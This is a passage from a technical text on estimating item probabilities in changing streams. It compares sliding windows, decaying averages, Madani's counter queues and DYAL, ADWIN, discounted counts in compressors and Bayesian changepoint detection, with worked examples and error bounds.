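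A predictor can ignore recency even if it isn't exchangeable. Method C, the escape rule used in compressors, does so because its forecasts depend only on the counts so far. After 500 ls commands and 500 cd commands, it gives the two equal probabilities, whether the cd commands filled the last 500 steps or were scattered throughout.

Campbell and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, local exchangeability, under which swapping observations from nearby times changes the probability of any event only slightly. For example, swapping two documents published a day apart should make little difference, even if swapping two published a decade apart would matter. They prove that, under a mild condition on the set of times, this assumption holds if and only if the data are independent draws from a distribution that varies over time, with a small expected difference between nearby times. Frequencies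 from a short stretch are then a reasonable estimate of the distribution during that stretch. The distribution can jump suddenly if the timing of jumps is spread out at random, but not if a jump has a positive probability of occurring at one particular moment.

### The delay after a change

Suppose an item has probability 0.25 for 1,000 steps and 0.025 from then on. On average it occurs 250 times before the change. After m further steps, its expected relative frequency is

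(250 + 0.025m)/(1,000 + m).

Madani accepts estimates within a factor of two for many purposes, so the frequency has to fall to 0.05. Solving for m gives another 8,000 steps.

A decaying average gives less weight to older observations. It moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 when the item occurs and towards 0 when it doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.01, the expected gap between the estimate and the true probability shrinks by 1% per step. Here the gap has to shrink by a factor of nine, from 0.225 to 0.025, which takes 219 steps.

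The table gives the delays for this and three other changes after 1,000 steps, again using expected counts. In the last row, the item disappears, so no positive estimate is ever within a factor of two. The target for that row is instead Madani's usual threshold for salient items.

| Change in probability | Target for the estimate | Steps for the overall average | Steps for the decaying average |
|---|---|---|---|
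| 0.25 to 0.025 | 0.05 or less | 8,000 | 219 |
| 0.025 to 0.25 | 0.125 or more | 800 | 59 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 or more | 1,000 | 69 |
| 0.25 to 0 | 0.01 or less | 24,000 | 321 |

The overall average's delay also grows in proportion to the age of the stream, so in an endless stream it reacts ever more slowly to changes. If the first item had kept its probability of 0.25 for 100,000 steps instead of 1,000, the overall average would need 800,000 more steps to come within a factor of two of the new probability, while the decaying average would still need 219.

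The delay is expensive. If we score only whether the item occurs, forecasting 0.25 when the true probability is 0.025 adds

0.025 ln(0.025/0.25) + 0.975 ln(0.975/0.75) = 0.198 nats

to the expected loss at each step. This excess shrinks as the overall average improves, but over the 8,000 steps it still adds up to about 290 nats. The decaying average loses about 14 nats while catching up. It loses roughly another 20 over the same 8,000 steps because its estimate never stops fluctuating.

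### How much of the past to use

The simplest way to forget old data is to compute frequencies from only the last r items. A longer window reduces chance error but includes older, less relevant items. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, work out the best compromise for k possible items when the distribution moves by at most D per step. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It equals the largest difference in the probability of any group of items.

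The first source of error is sampling. If an item has an average probability p over the window, its frequency differs from p by at most √(p/r) on average. The sum of √p over k items is at most √k, with equality when all the items are equally common. The expected sampling error is half the sum of these differences, so it is at most ½√(k/r).

The second is drift. The distribution i steps ago is at most iD away from the current one, so the average distribution over the window is less than rD away. The total error is therefore at most

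½√(k/r) + rD.

This is smallest when r = (k/16D²)^(1/3), so the best window is of order (k/D²)^(1/3) and its error of order (kD)^(1/3).

With 20 items and a drift of 0.0001 per step, the best window is 500 steps. The error bound is then 0.15, of which 0.10 is sampling error and 0.05 is drift error. A window of 50 steps gives a bound of 0.32, nearly all of it from sampling error, and a window of 5,000 steps gives 0.53, nearly all of it from drift. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long and the error bound would be half as large.

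Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no method can reduce this error by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In the proof, they pair up the items and, in some of the pairs, shift a little probability from one item to the other. By the time the past items are enough to tell which pairs are changing, the distribution has already moved a distance of order (kD)^(1/3).

Mazzetto and Upfal also have a result for a predictor that forecasts forever, which is more relevant to an endless stream. They construct streams on which the average error stays at the order of (kD)^(1/3) however long the predictor runs. These streams consist of blocks that each start and end with all items equally likely, so earlier blocks don't help to predict the current one. With a fixed distribution, the error would shrink towards zero as √(k/n).

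Averaging over the whole past fails when changes accumulate. In the worst case, every small change moves the distribution further from where it was. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which changes don't accumulate. One item always has probability 1 − D, and the remaining D goes to a different item at each step. The distribution changes at every step, but any two of its versions are only D apart. A stream with a low, steady rate of typing errors looks much like this, and the errors are no reason to discard old data.

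The best window depends heavily on how fast changes accumulate. If the distribution wanders back and forth, its distance from an earlier version may grow only as the square root of the number of steps between them. With √r × D as the drift error and the same k and D, the best window is about 22,000 steps instead of 500.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula has little direct use because nobody knows D. A predictor can't measure the drift step by step either, since it receives only one item from each distribution. Mazzetto avoids the problem by comparing windows of different lengths.

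The method computes the item frequencies over the last 1, 2, 4, 8, ... items and uses them to bound each window's sampling error. If the distribution has been stable, the estimates from a short and a long window should agree to within their sampling errors, so the method moves to longer windows as long as they agree. When the distance between two estimates reaches three times the shorter window's error bound plus the longer window's, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the method uses the longest window it has accepted. Mazzetto proves that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best achievable trade-off, apart from a term that grows extremely slowly with the window length.

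An earlier method by Mazzetto and Upfal also adapted to unknown drift, but it required a fixed list of items of known length. Mazzetto notes that an online retailer's list changes whenever products enter or leave the inventory. The newer method works for changing lists, including infinite ones, because its bound on the sampling error depends on how probability is spread across the items, not on how many items exist. For a window of r steps, an item with probability p adds √(p/r) to the bound if p is at least 1/r, and p if the item is rarer. Suppose one item has probability 0.9 and 99 others share the rest equally. With k = 100 items and a window of 500 steps, √(k/r) is 0.45, while the terms in Mazzetto's bound sum to only 0.14. Even infinitely many items rarer than 1/r add no more than their total probability.

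This result fits the open-ended task better than the other bounds, but it mostly describes how the error scales. The proof uses large constants. With 20 equally common items and a 5% chance of failure, the disagreement needed to stop exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, until the shorter window contains more than 1,000 items. If a long-running stream replaced all its items at once, the method would keep averaging over at least half of the past for more than 1,000 steps. Smaller constants would make it react faster, but the proof would no longer apply. Madani notes that Mazzetto didn't test the method on data.

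### A fixed prior on change

A Bayesian could object that none of this requires forgetting. A predictor can start with a single joint distribution over all possible streams, update it only by conditioning, and still favour recent observations, as long as that distribution allows for change.

Yu and Cohen, in *Sequential effects*, compare two Bayesian models for a sequence in which each trial either repeats the previous stimulus or alternates. In the fixed belief model, repetition has one unknown probability throughout. In the dynamic belief model, this probability stays the same from one trial to the next with probability α and is otherwise redrawn from a fixed distribution. The dynamic model isn't exchangeable, because a run of recent repetitions suggests that the probability of repetition is currently high. Its forecasts come close to those of a decaying average, even though it follows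 Bayes' rule exactly. An exchangeable prior makes forecasts ignore the order of past trials, but Bayesian prediction doesn't require such a prior.

The prior still has to specify how often changes occur, and a predictor whose prior sets this rate too high predicts less well when nothing changes. For example, in a stable stream, a decaying average with learning rate β estimates a probability p with a variance of about (β/2)p(1 − p), which adds about β/4 nats to the expected loss per step. With a learning rate of 0.01, this comes to 25 nats over 10,000 steps. The overall average loses about 5 nats over the same period, and its additional loss per step keeps shrinking.

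Yu and Cohen argue that people are at a similar disadvantage. They reanalysed an experiment in which people pressed buttons to indicate whether a letter o was small or large. The order was random, so recent trials didn't help predict the next one. People still responded faster and more accurately when a stimulus continued a recent run of repetitions or alternations. The fixed belief model predicts that this effect should fade as evidence accumulates, but it was just as strong in the second half of the experiment as in the first. The dynamic model fitted the data well with α = 0.77, which means a change about every four trials.

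On a random sequence, Yu and Cohen's approximate formula for the dynamic model gives forecasts that fluctuate around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. These fluctuations would add about 70 nats of log loss over the experiment's 1,560 trials, compared with about 4 for the fixed model. Yu and Cohen suggest that relying on recent trials is useful outside the laboratory, where truly random sequences may be rare and patterns tend to last for a while.

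However, the experiment doesn't show that people expect change. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, propose that the brain uses limited resources to maintain precise beliefs, which also leads to exponential forgetting. They asked people to predict which of two rods lightning would strike. The probability was fixed within each block, and people watched 200 strikes before making 200 predictions. At every probability from 0.05 to 0.95, people were more likely to predict a rod if lightning had just struck it. In some cases, strikes further back had the opposite effect, which the limited-resource model also reproduced. Forgetting may come from limited resources as well as from an expectation of change. Madani gives both reasons for limiting a predictor's memory and notes that they can conflict.

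### Why some stability has to be assumed

If probabilities change fast enough, no method can track them. Suppose that before every step someone secretly tosses a fair coin and sets the probability of ls to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with cd as the only alternative. A predictor that has only the past items can't do better than a forecast of 0.5, which gives a log loss of 0.69 nats at every step, while an observer who knew the current probability would have zero loss.

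Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, study decisions whose losses change over time. They add up the changes in the loss function from each step to the next. They prove that if this total can grow in proportion to the number of steps, no method can guarantee that its average excess loss over the moving optimum will approach zero. If the total has to grow more slowly, some methods can. Even a fixed total amount of change makes the problem much harder. In one of their settings, it raises the excess loss over T steps from order log T to order √T.

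Steady drift is on the unfavourable side of this divide, because a drift of D per step adds up to DT over T steps. A predictor therefore can't make its error vanish, but Mazzetto and Upfal's result implies that it can keep the error near (kD)^(1/3) indefinitely, which is small if the drift is slow.

The coin-toss stream also shows that we can't always tell from the data alone whether a stream is changing. Someone who sees only the commands could describe the stream as stable, with ls and cd each having probability 0.5. This description and the one that includes the coin give every sequence of commands the same probability, so no record of commands could be evidence for one over the other. The description that includes the coin is more useful only to someone who can find out how the coin landed.

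An adversary who knows how the predictor works can do more damage than random change. Madani's adversary drops each item once the predictor gives it a positive probability, so learning faster only makes the predictor replace one useless forecast with another. Lee and Zrnic's guarantee for retraining doesn't cover such adversaries, because it requires the stream to respond smoothly to the forecast. Dawid's rule for yes-or-no outcomes, for instance, violates this requirement because the outcome flips as soon as the forecast crosses 0.5.

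Any claim that a predictor tracks change therefore needs an assumption about how the stream behaves. Mazzetto and Upfal limit the drift, and Madani assumes stable periods that are long enough to learn from. The length needed depends on the item's probability. An item with probability 0.25 occurs ten times in about 40 steps, while an item with probability 0.01 takes about 1,000. The common item's probability could change several times while the predictor collects ten observations of the rare one. A window short enough to follow the common item would then contain too few occurrences of the rare item to estimate its probability.

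## Forgetting old data with windows, decaying averages and queues

Forgetting old data helps a predictor follow changes and saves memory. Memory matters in Prediction Games because each of possibly millions of concepts keeps its own records. Madani studies sliding windows, decaying averages, short queues of counters, and DYAL, a hybrid of averages and queues.

### A sliding window

To compute frequencies over a sliding window of the last K items, a predictor stores those items in order and keeps a count for each distinct item. When an item arrives, the predictor adds it to the end and raises its count by 1, then removes the oldest item and lowers that item's count by 1. At most two counts change per step, regardless of the window's length.

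After the ten commands (ls, cd, ls, vi, ls, cd, make, ls, git, vi), a window of four contains make, ls, git and vi, so each gets a probability of 0.25. cd gets a probability of 0, which is right if the user has finished moving between directories, but the log loss is infinite if the next command is cd.

The length K has to suit every item. If K is 1,000, the window holds about ten occurrences of an item with probability 0.01. But the share of a new item with probability 0.25 then rises by 0.00025 per step on average, so it takes 500 steps, or about 125 occurrences, to reach half the right value. The predictor also has to store all 1,000 items, even if only a handful are distinct.

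### The sparse decaying average

A decaying average needs no list of past items. Madani's version, the sparse exponentiated moving average, stores one probability for each item it has seen and starts with none. Each update has two phases:

1. Weaken: multiply every stored probability by 1 − β, where β is the learning rate.
2. Strengthen: add β to the probability of the item that arrived, creating an entry for it if necessary.

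With β = 0.1, the first ls gets a probability of 0.1. When cd arrives, ls falls to 0.09 and cd gets 0.1. The second ls reduces cd to 0.09 and raises ls to 0.081 + 0.1 = 0.181. After the fourth command, vi, the probabilities are 0.163 for ls, 0.081 for cd and 0.1 for vi, which add up to 0.344. An observation from i steps ago contributes β(1 − β)ⁱ to the estimate, so its influence fades gradually instead of ending all at once as in a window.

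If the stored probabilities add up to s, each update changes their sum to (1 − β)s + β, which multiplies the remainder 1 − s by 1 − β. The sum therefore never exceeds 1, so the forecast is always a semi-distribution. However, the remainder is a poor estimate of the new-item probability because it shrinks at the same pace whether or not new items keep arriving. With a learning rate of 0.01, it falls below 0.01 after 459 steps.

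Items that appear only once also get entries. With a rate of 0.001, a typing error gets a probability of 0.001, which is below Madani's usual threshold of 0.01 for salient items. Madani drops such small values before scoring a forecast, which returns their probability to the remainder. With a rate of 0.05, the same error looks salient for the next 32 steps.

### How fast the average approaches the truth

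Suppose an item's true probability is p and the current estimate is a. With probability p the item occurs and the estimate becomes (1 − β)a + β. Otherwise it becomes (1 − β)a. The expected new estimate is therefore (1 − β)a + βp, and the expected error after the update is

p − [(1 − β)a + βp] = (1 − β)(p − a).

This is why a learning rate of 0.01 shrank the expected error by 1% per step in the earlier examples. Even so, most individual updates can make an estimate worse. If a rare item's estimate is too low, most steps lower it further because the item doesn't occur. When the item does occur, its estimate rises by a much larger amount, which outweighs the decreases on average.

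Madani also bounds the time until the estimate a first comes within β of p. An occurrence raises a by β(1 − a) and any other step lowers it by βa. No update moves a by more than β, so getting there takes at least order 1/β steps. While a is more than β away from p, its expected move towards p is β times the distance, which is more than β². The distance is at most 1, so the expected time is at most of order 1/β².

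For β = 0.01, the upper bound is 10,000 steps. This is very pessimistic because it assumes the smallest possible progress at every step, although progress is faster when the estimate is further from the true probability. In the earlier example of an item that disappeared, the expected error fell from 0.25 to 0.01 in 321 steps. Madani suspects from simulations that the true time grows roughly in proportion to 1/β.

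The estimate may not stay close to the true probability p after first getting there, because it keeps fluctuating with the variance given earlier, about (β/2)p(1 − p). The table shows the corresponding standard deviation as a percentage of p, and the expected time for an estimate starting at 0 to reach p/2.

| Learning rate | Steps to reach half of p | Fluctuation at p = 0.25 | Fluctuation at p = 0.01 |
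|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 40% | 228% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 12% | 71% |
| 0.001 | 693 | 4% | 22% |

A rate of 0.01 works well for an item with probability 0.25 but is nearly useless for one with probability 0.01, because the rarer item's estimate roughly doubles each time it occurs. Madani's rule of thumb is a rate of about a tenth of the probability being estimated. A predictor that tracks probabilities down to 0.01 would then need a rate of 0.001. At that rate, a new item with probability 0.25 must occur about 173 times before its estimate reaches half the correct value.

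The decaying average thus has much the same weakness as the window, but it needs far less memory. With a rate of 0.01, it fluctuates as much as an estimate from a window of 199 steps.

### A rate that falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3

Common items get good estimates sooner if the learning rate β starts high and then falls. After each update, Madani replaces β with 1/(1/β + 1), so a rate that starts at 1 falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Madani calls this harmonic decay.

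This schedule reproduces plain counting. Suppose that after t − 1 steps the estimate is the item's relative frequency, c/(t − 1), where c is its number of occurrences. At step t the rate is 1/t, so weakening multiplies the estimate by (t − 1)/t and gives c/t. If the item occurs, strengthening adds 1/t and gives (c + 1)/t. Either result is the new relative frequency. For the commands ls, cd, ls and vi, the successive estimates for ls are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, as in the original table of forecasts.

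The reciprocal of the rate is then the number of observations behind the estimate. Madani stops lowering the rate at a minimum so that the predictor can keep following changes. With a minimum of 0.001, the predictor counts for the first 1,000 steps and then becomes an ordinary decaying average. The number of steps needed to get within a constant factor of a probability p is of order 1/p, so a rate chosen to suit rare items no longer slows the estimates for common ones.

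This advantage exists only at the start of the stream, because the rate never rises again. An item that first appears at step 5,000 is learned as slowly as it would be with a fixed rate of 0.001. Starting with a rate of 1 also leaves no probability for new items, just as relative frequencies do.

### Why items shouldn't share a rate

When all items share one rate, raising it to learn a new item faster can make the estimates of unchanged items much less accurate. Suppose item A has had a steady probability of 0.03 and a good estimate, and the predictor raises the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 to learn a new item B. A has about a 40% chance of not appearing in the next 30 steps. If it doesn't appear, its estimate falls to 0.0013, whereas at the old rate it would have fallen only to 0.029. A's next occurrence then raises the estimate to about 0.10.

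Madani argues that learning about B should not change A's estimate unless the two are related, for instance because B is replacing A. This requires a separate learning rate for each item and a way to decide when to raise it.

### A queue of counters for each item

The queue method has no learning rate. For each item it keeps a short queue of counters, typically three or five:

- When the item occurs, the predictor opens a new counter for it and sets it to 1.
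- At every step without the item, the predictor adds 1 to the item's newest counter and leaves the older ones unchanged.
- When the queue is full, opening a new counter removes the oldest.

Each finished counter holds the number of steps from one occurrence of the item to the next. If a queue has k counters that sum to Y, the item's estimated probability is (k − 1)/(Y − 1). With only one counter the estimate is 0, so an item must occur twice before it gets a positive probability.

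In the ten-command example, ls occurs at steps 1, 3, 5 and 8. With room for three counters, the queue after step 10 contains 2 (for steps 3 and 4), 3 (for steps 5 to 7) and 3 (for steps 8 to 10). These sum to 8, so the estimate for ls is 2/7, or 0.29. The estimates are 1/8 for cd and 1/6 for vi. The commands make and git have each occurred only once, so their estimates are 0, which leaves 0.42 for everything else.

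A queue with k counters covers an item's last k occurrences, which span about k/p steps on average if the item has probability p. With three counters, the history is about 12 steps long for an item with probability 0.25 and about 300 for an item with probability 0.01. The window length therefore adapts to each item's frequency, and nobody has to choose it.

### The reason for the minus ones

The obvious estimate, k/Y, is too high on average. With one finished counter, the estimate is 1/Y, which averages 0.047 for an item with probability 0.01. With three counters, k/Y is still about 50% too high on average for rare items.

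The count runs backwards through the stream from the current step and stops at the k-th occurrence of the item, Y steps back. The furthest of these Y steps therefore always contains the item, so it carries no information about how common the item is. Subtracting 1 from both k and Y removes that step.

Within a stable period, the corrected estimate equals the item's true probability, p, on average. For a given Y, the other k − 1 occurrences are equally likely to fall on any of the Y − 1 nearer steps, so the most recent step contains the item with probability (k − 1)/(Y − 1). The overall probability that this step contains the item is p, so the average of (k − 1)/(Y − 1) over all possible values of Y must equal p. Madani uses a form of this argument for finished counters, and cites a proof that no other unbiased estimate from the same counters has a smaller variance. The argument also applies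 to the unfinished newest counter if we work backwards in time.

When an item disappears, only its newest counter keeps growing, so an estimate from the finished counters alone would never fall. For example, if an item with probability 0.25 has three counters that total 12 when it disappears, the estimate from all three is 2/(11 + m) after m more steps, which falls below 0.01 after 190 steps.

The estimates are unbiased but very noisy. For a rare item, a queue of three counters gives an estimate that is wrong by more than a factor of two about 32% of the time. This falls to 15% with five counters and 3% with ten, but more counters cover a longer history, so the estimate reacts more slowly to change.

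### Estimates that add up to more than 1

Because each item has its own window, the estimates may not sum to 1. In the stream AAABBBB, with three counters per item, A's counters are 1, 1 and 1 after the three As. The four Bs then raise the newest one to 5, so the total is 7 and the estimate for A is (3 − 1)/(7 − 1) = 2/6. The fourth B pushes the oldest counter out of B's full queue, which leaves 1, 1 and 1. The estimate for B is therefore (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1, and the two estimates sum to 4/3.

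The two estimates add up to 1.33. A's estimate uses all seven steps, while B's uses only the last three, all of which were B. Over the same seven steps, the relative frequencies would have been 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B. Dividing both estimates by their sum gives 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. This is a valid forecast, but it leaves no probability for a new item. Madani scales the estimates down slightly further when scoring the method, so that at least 0.01 remains.

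With two counters per item, the stream AABBCCDD gives estimates of 1/7, 1/5, 1/3 and 1, which add up to an even larger total of 1.68. Adding more pairs of new items would make the total grow without limit, though very slowly. Madani proves a partial safeguard for a version that gives an item a positive probability only once its queue is full. In that version, fewer than m items can have estimates above 1/m at the same time, for any whole number m greater than 1.

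### DYAL, a hybrid of averages and queues

Queues react quickly but give noisy estimates, while a decaying average with a low rate is steady but slow. DYAL, short for "dynamic adjustment of the learning rate", uses both. For each item, it keeps a queue of three counters and a running probability with its own learning rate. It forecasts with the running probability and uses the queue to set a starting value for new items and to check the estimates of familiar ones.

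When an item arrives, DYAL does the following:

1. It reads the item's queue estimate, then updates all the queues.
2. It weakens every other item's running probability at that item's own rate. If an item's queue estimate is significantly lower than its running probability, DYAL switches to the queue estimate instead.
3. If the arriving item had no queue estimate in step 1, the update ends here. Otherwise DYAL strengthens the item's running probability at its own rate, or switches to the queue estimate if that is significantly higher or if the item has no running probability yet.

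After a switch, the item's learning rate becomes 1/Y, where Y is the total of its counters. It then falls harmonically to a minimum such as 0.001. A reset estimate starts with roughly the learning rate it would have if DYAL had been counting since the oldest occurrence in the queue. The other items keep their own rates.

In DYAL, a one-off item lowers the other items' probabilities without gaining any itself. The lost probability is added to the remainder, which in a stable period settles near the share of the stream made up of items too rare to track. DYAL's remainder therefore estimates that share, unlike the remainder of the plain decaying average.

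To decide whether two estimates differ significantly, DYAL uses a binomial-tail test. If the running probability a were correct, how likely would it be to see a share as extreme as the queue estimate q in Y steps? This probability is at most e⁻ˢ, where

S = Y × [q ln(q/a) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − a))].

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, so the test takes only a few operations. Madani normally requires S to be at least 5, which makes the bound 0.0067, and describes this as 99% confidence.

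Suppose an item with a running probability of 0.25 disappears when its counters total 12. After 26 steps without the item, the total is 38 and the score reaches 5. DYAL then resets the running probability to 2/37, or 0.054, with a rate of 1/38. From then on, harmonic decay makes the running probability fall exactly as the queue estimate does, and it drops below 0.01 about 190 steps after the item disappeared. A decaying average with a fixed rate of 0.001 would take about 3,200 steps to fall that far.

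DYAL can be slower to detect a rise. Suppose an item's running probability is 0.025 and its true probability jumps to 0.25. Three counters with a total of 9 give a queue estimate of exactly 0.25, but the score is only 3.4, so DYAL keeps the old value. The score exceeds 5 only if the total is 5 or less, and the queue estimate is then at least 0.5. DYAL therefore resets only after an unusually dense cluster of occurrences, and the new estimate is at least twice the true probability. The new learning rate of 1/5 or more allows a quick correction. A longer queue would make the test more sensitive to such rises but would use more memory.

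False alarms are also more common than one might expect from the 99% figure, because DYAL tests every item at every step. By a rough calculation, a rare item whose running probability is exactly right has its estimate falsely reset downward once every 550 occurrences. Each false reset cuts the estimate to about a fifth of its proper value, and the estimate takes a while to recover.

DYAL can raise an item's probability only by drawing on probability not already assigned, so the running probabilities never add up to more than 1. This can delay the estimate for a new item. If familiar items have a combined probability of 0.95 and a new item starts to make up half of the stream, its estimate can't reach 0.5 until the estimates of the items it displaced have fallen.

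A simpler hybrid might combine a fast decaying average with a slow one. Madani objects that a fast average can't distinguish one-off items from salient items whose probabilities are below its learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, any item that has just occurred has an estimate of at least 0.1, whether it is a typing error or a command with a steady probability of 0.03. A queue separates them better, because it gives no estimate until an item has recurred, and the estimate is low if the recurrence took a long time.

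### Pruning, memory and cost

New items keep arriving, so any method that stores something for each item needs a rule for removing old ones. Madani's queue method checks its records periodically, for example every 1,000 steps. If there are at least 200 items, it removes those that have gone longest without occurring, as measured by each item's newest counter, until 100 remain. It also removes any item whose newest counter exceeds a limit such as 100,000. Without this limit, an item that occurred once in a stream with few other items would stay forever, and its counter would keep growing.

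The number of items kept should be larger than 1 divided by the smallest probability of interest, or there may not be room for all the salient items. Even then, many one-off items can push out a salient one. If one-off items make up half of the stream, they fill 100 places in about 200 steps. An item with probability 0.01 has about a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 steps, so it would often lose its place. If one-off items made up only a tenth of the stream, they would take about 1,000 steps to fill the places, and the item would very rarely be lost.

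DYAL prunes its queues in the same way and deletes the matching probabilities and rates. It also drops a running probability as soon as both that probability and the queue estimate are below the salience threshold.

The table compares what each method stores and does. Here k is the number of counters per queue and p is an item's probability.

| Method | Memory | Work per update | Steps of history behind an estimate |
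|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The last K items and their counts | At most two counts | K |
| Decaying average | One probability per item | Every stored item | Fading, mostly within a few times 1/β |
| Queues | Up to k counters per item | Every stored item | About k/p |
| DYAL | A probability, a rate and up to k counters per item | Every stored item | About k/p after a reset, then growing |

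With a threshold of 0.01, there are at most a few hundred stored items to update. For much smaller probabilities, such as one in a million, updating every item at every step would be too slow. Madani therefore describes a variant of the queue method that stores the times of an item's last k occurrences instead of counters. The time since the oldest stored occurrence equals Y − 1, so the estimate is k − 1 divided by that time. For ls after step 10, the stored times are 3, 5 and 8, and the estimate is 2/(10 − 3) = 2/7, as before. Each update changes only the record of the item that arrived. A full forecast still requires a pass over all the items, so the variant saves time mainly when someone needs the probabilities of only a few items.

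### Adaptive windows

A window can also change its length in response to the data, as in Mazzetto's method. The best-known method of this kind is ADWIN ("adaptive windowing"), which Bifet and Gavaldà designed so that users wouldn't have to guess how fast a stream changes (*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, 2007). ADWIN adds each new value to its window, then checks whether it can split the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If so, it discards the older part (*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, 2023). For instance, if ls made up half of the older 200 commands in a window and a tenth of the newer 200, ADWIN would keep only the newer 200. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how sensitive the comparison is.

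Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on ADWIN's rates of false alarms and missed changes, but Madani doesn't prove such bounds for DYAL. A more efficient version of ADWIN summarises older values in blocks of increasing size, so its memory grows only with the logarithm of the window length. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) lists three recent classifiers that use ADWIN to detect drift.

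However, ADWIN tracks the average of a single series of numbers, which *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) assumes are between 0 and 1. To track a stream of items, a predictor would need to run a separate copy of ADWIN for each item, on a series of 1s and 0s that record whether the item occurred. Each item would then have its own window, as in the queue method, but this would use more memory and computation than the queues. A single adaptive window for the whole stream would use less of both, but a change in one common item could make the predictor discard the history it needs for rare items.

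### Discounted counts in data compression

Compression programs have long used a cruder way of forgetting. Mattern (2013), in *On Probability Estimation via Relative Frequencies and Discount*, analyses a common version that keeps a count for each letter of a known alphabet and forecasts with their relative frequencies. When the total is about to exceed a limit, the program multiplies every count by a constant such as 1/2 and rounds down, replacing any resulting 0 with 1.

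Suppose the limit is 64 and the counts for a four-command alphabet are ls 40, cd 20, vi 3 and make 1. The next ls would take the total to 65, so the program reduces the counts to 20, 10, 1 and 1 before adding 1 for the new ls. Every earlier observation now has about half as much weight as a new one. The program repeats this roughly every 32 steps, so old observations lose weight in jumps rather than gradually. Keeping the counts small also saves memory, which matters because a compressor may use millions of such models.

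*Generalized Probability Smoothing* (Mattern, 2017) studies a method even closer to the sparse decaying average. The PAQ family of compressors shrinks all the probabilities and then raises that of the letter that occurred, as described above. An improved version divides a small fraction ε of the added probability equally among the other letters. With 256 possible letters and ε = 0.01, the probability of an absent letter settles at 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. If that letter then occurs, the log loss is about 10 nats instead of infinity.

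Mattern proves a bound on this method's total log loss relative to a reference that is given the times when the distribution changes and uses the best fixed forecast in each segment. The bound depends on the total size of the changes and not just on their number, so many small changes can add as little to the bound as one large one. But the bound also grows with the size of the alphabet, and the guaranteed minimum probability shrinks towards 0 as the alphabet grows, so neither guarantee holds for a stream with no limit on the number of possible items.

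## Averaging over possible times of change

When DYAL detects a possible change in an item's probability, it either keeps the old estimate or replaces it. A predictor can instead keep several hypotheses about when the stream last changed, make a forecast under each one, and average the forecasts, giving the most weight to the hypotheses whose past forecasts were best.

### The Bayesian changepoint recursion

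*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) models the stream as a series of stable periods, each with a distribution unrelated to the earlier ones. Each hypothesis specifies the run length, the number of items since the last change. A run length of 0 means the next item will start a new period.

Every hypothesis needs a predictor that uses only the items in its own run. In an open-ended stream, this could be a Chinese restaurant process that restarts with empty counts after each change. Each step then has four parts:

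1. Average the hypotheses' forecasts, using their current weights.
2. When the item arrives, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that item, and add the item to its counts.
3. Move a fraction h of every weight to a fresh hypothesis with run length 0 and empty counts. The rest of the weight stays where it is, and those run lengths grow by 1.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

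The fraction h, called the hazard, is the probability that a period ends now, given that it has lasted this long. If periods last 100 items on average and are equally likely to end at any step, h is always 0.01. If every period lasts exactly 200 items, h is 0 until the run length reaches 200, when it becomes 1.

Fearnhead and Liu derived this recursion independently in the same year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), one of several later works to use it. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) applies it to predictors that also receive some input before each outcome.

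### Twenty As and then a B

Suppose the first 20 items are all A and the next is B. Just before B arrives, the probability that a new period is about to start is 0.01. The Chinese restaurant process has a concentration of 1, and we ignore changes at any other time.

If there was no change, the counts contain 20 As, so a new item has probability 1/21. If a new period has just started, the counts are empty and the first item is certain to be new. In both cases the predictor also needs ν(B), the probability that a new item has the name B. After B arrives, the probability of a change is therefore

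0.01 × ν(B) / [0.01 × ν(B) + 0.99 × ν(B)/21] = 0.175.

The factor ν(B) cancels, so B's name is no evidence about whether the stream has changed. A long, unlikely name only gives a higher log loss at this step than a short, likely one. The table shows what happens if more Bs follow.

| Item | Its probability without a change | Its probability with a change | Probability of the change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
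| First B | ν(B)/21 | ν(B) | 0.175 |
| Second B | 1/22 | 1/2 | 0.70 |
| Third B | 2/23 | 2/3 | 0.95 |

The averaged forecast gives B a probability of 0.125 after the first B and 0.49 after the second. A Chinese restaurant process that never restarts would give only 0.045 and 0.087. Averaging therefore raises an item's probability modestly after one occurrence, which may be a typing error, and sharply once the item recurs.

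The name's probability cancels only because B was new under both hypotheses. Suppose A occurs again immediately after the first B. Without a change, A has probability 20/22. With a change, A has not yet occurred in the new period, so its probability is ν(A)/2. If ν(A) is 0.001, the probability of a change falls from 0.175 to about 0.0001.

This is the right response to a typing error, but it causes trouble when a change affects only some items. A user who starts using B may keep using A as well. Under a hypothesis that restarts the counts, each familiar item is treated as new when it next appears, and predicting its name adds to the loss. For `make`, this added 16.5 nats under the simple spelling model. The recursion may therefore miss a real change for a long time. One remedy is for all the hypotheses to share a ν that favours items from anywhere in the past. The four steps still work, because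 they need only a forecast from each hypothesis, but this breaks Adams and MacKay's assumption that the periods are unrelated.

The number of hypotheses grows by one at every step. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest run lengths when their combined weight is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average work per step then depends on the typical run length, but in the worst case it still grows with the length of the stream.

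They tried the method on magnetic measurements from a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index, and the dates of coal-mining disasters. In their plots, the inferred changes in the well data match visible jumps. However, they didn't compare the method's forecasts with any other predictor's, and none of the three series consists of unordered items.

### The cost of not knowing when changes occur

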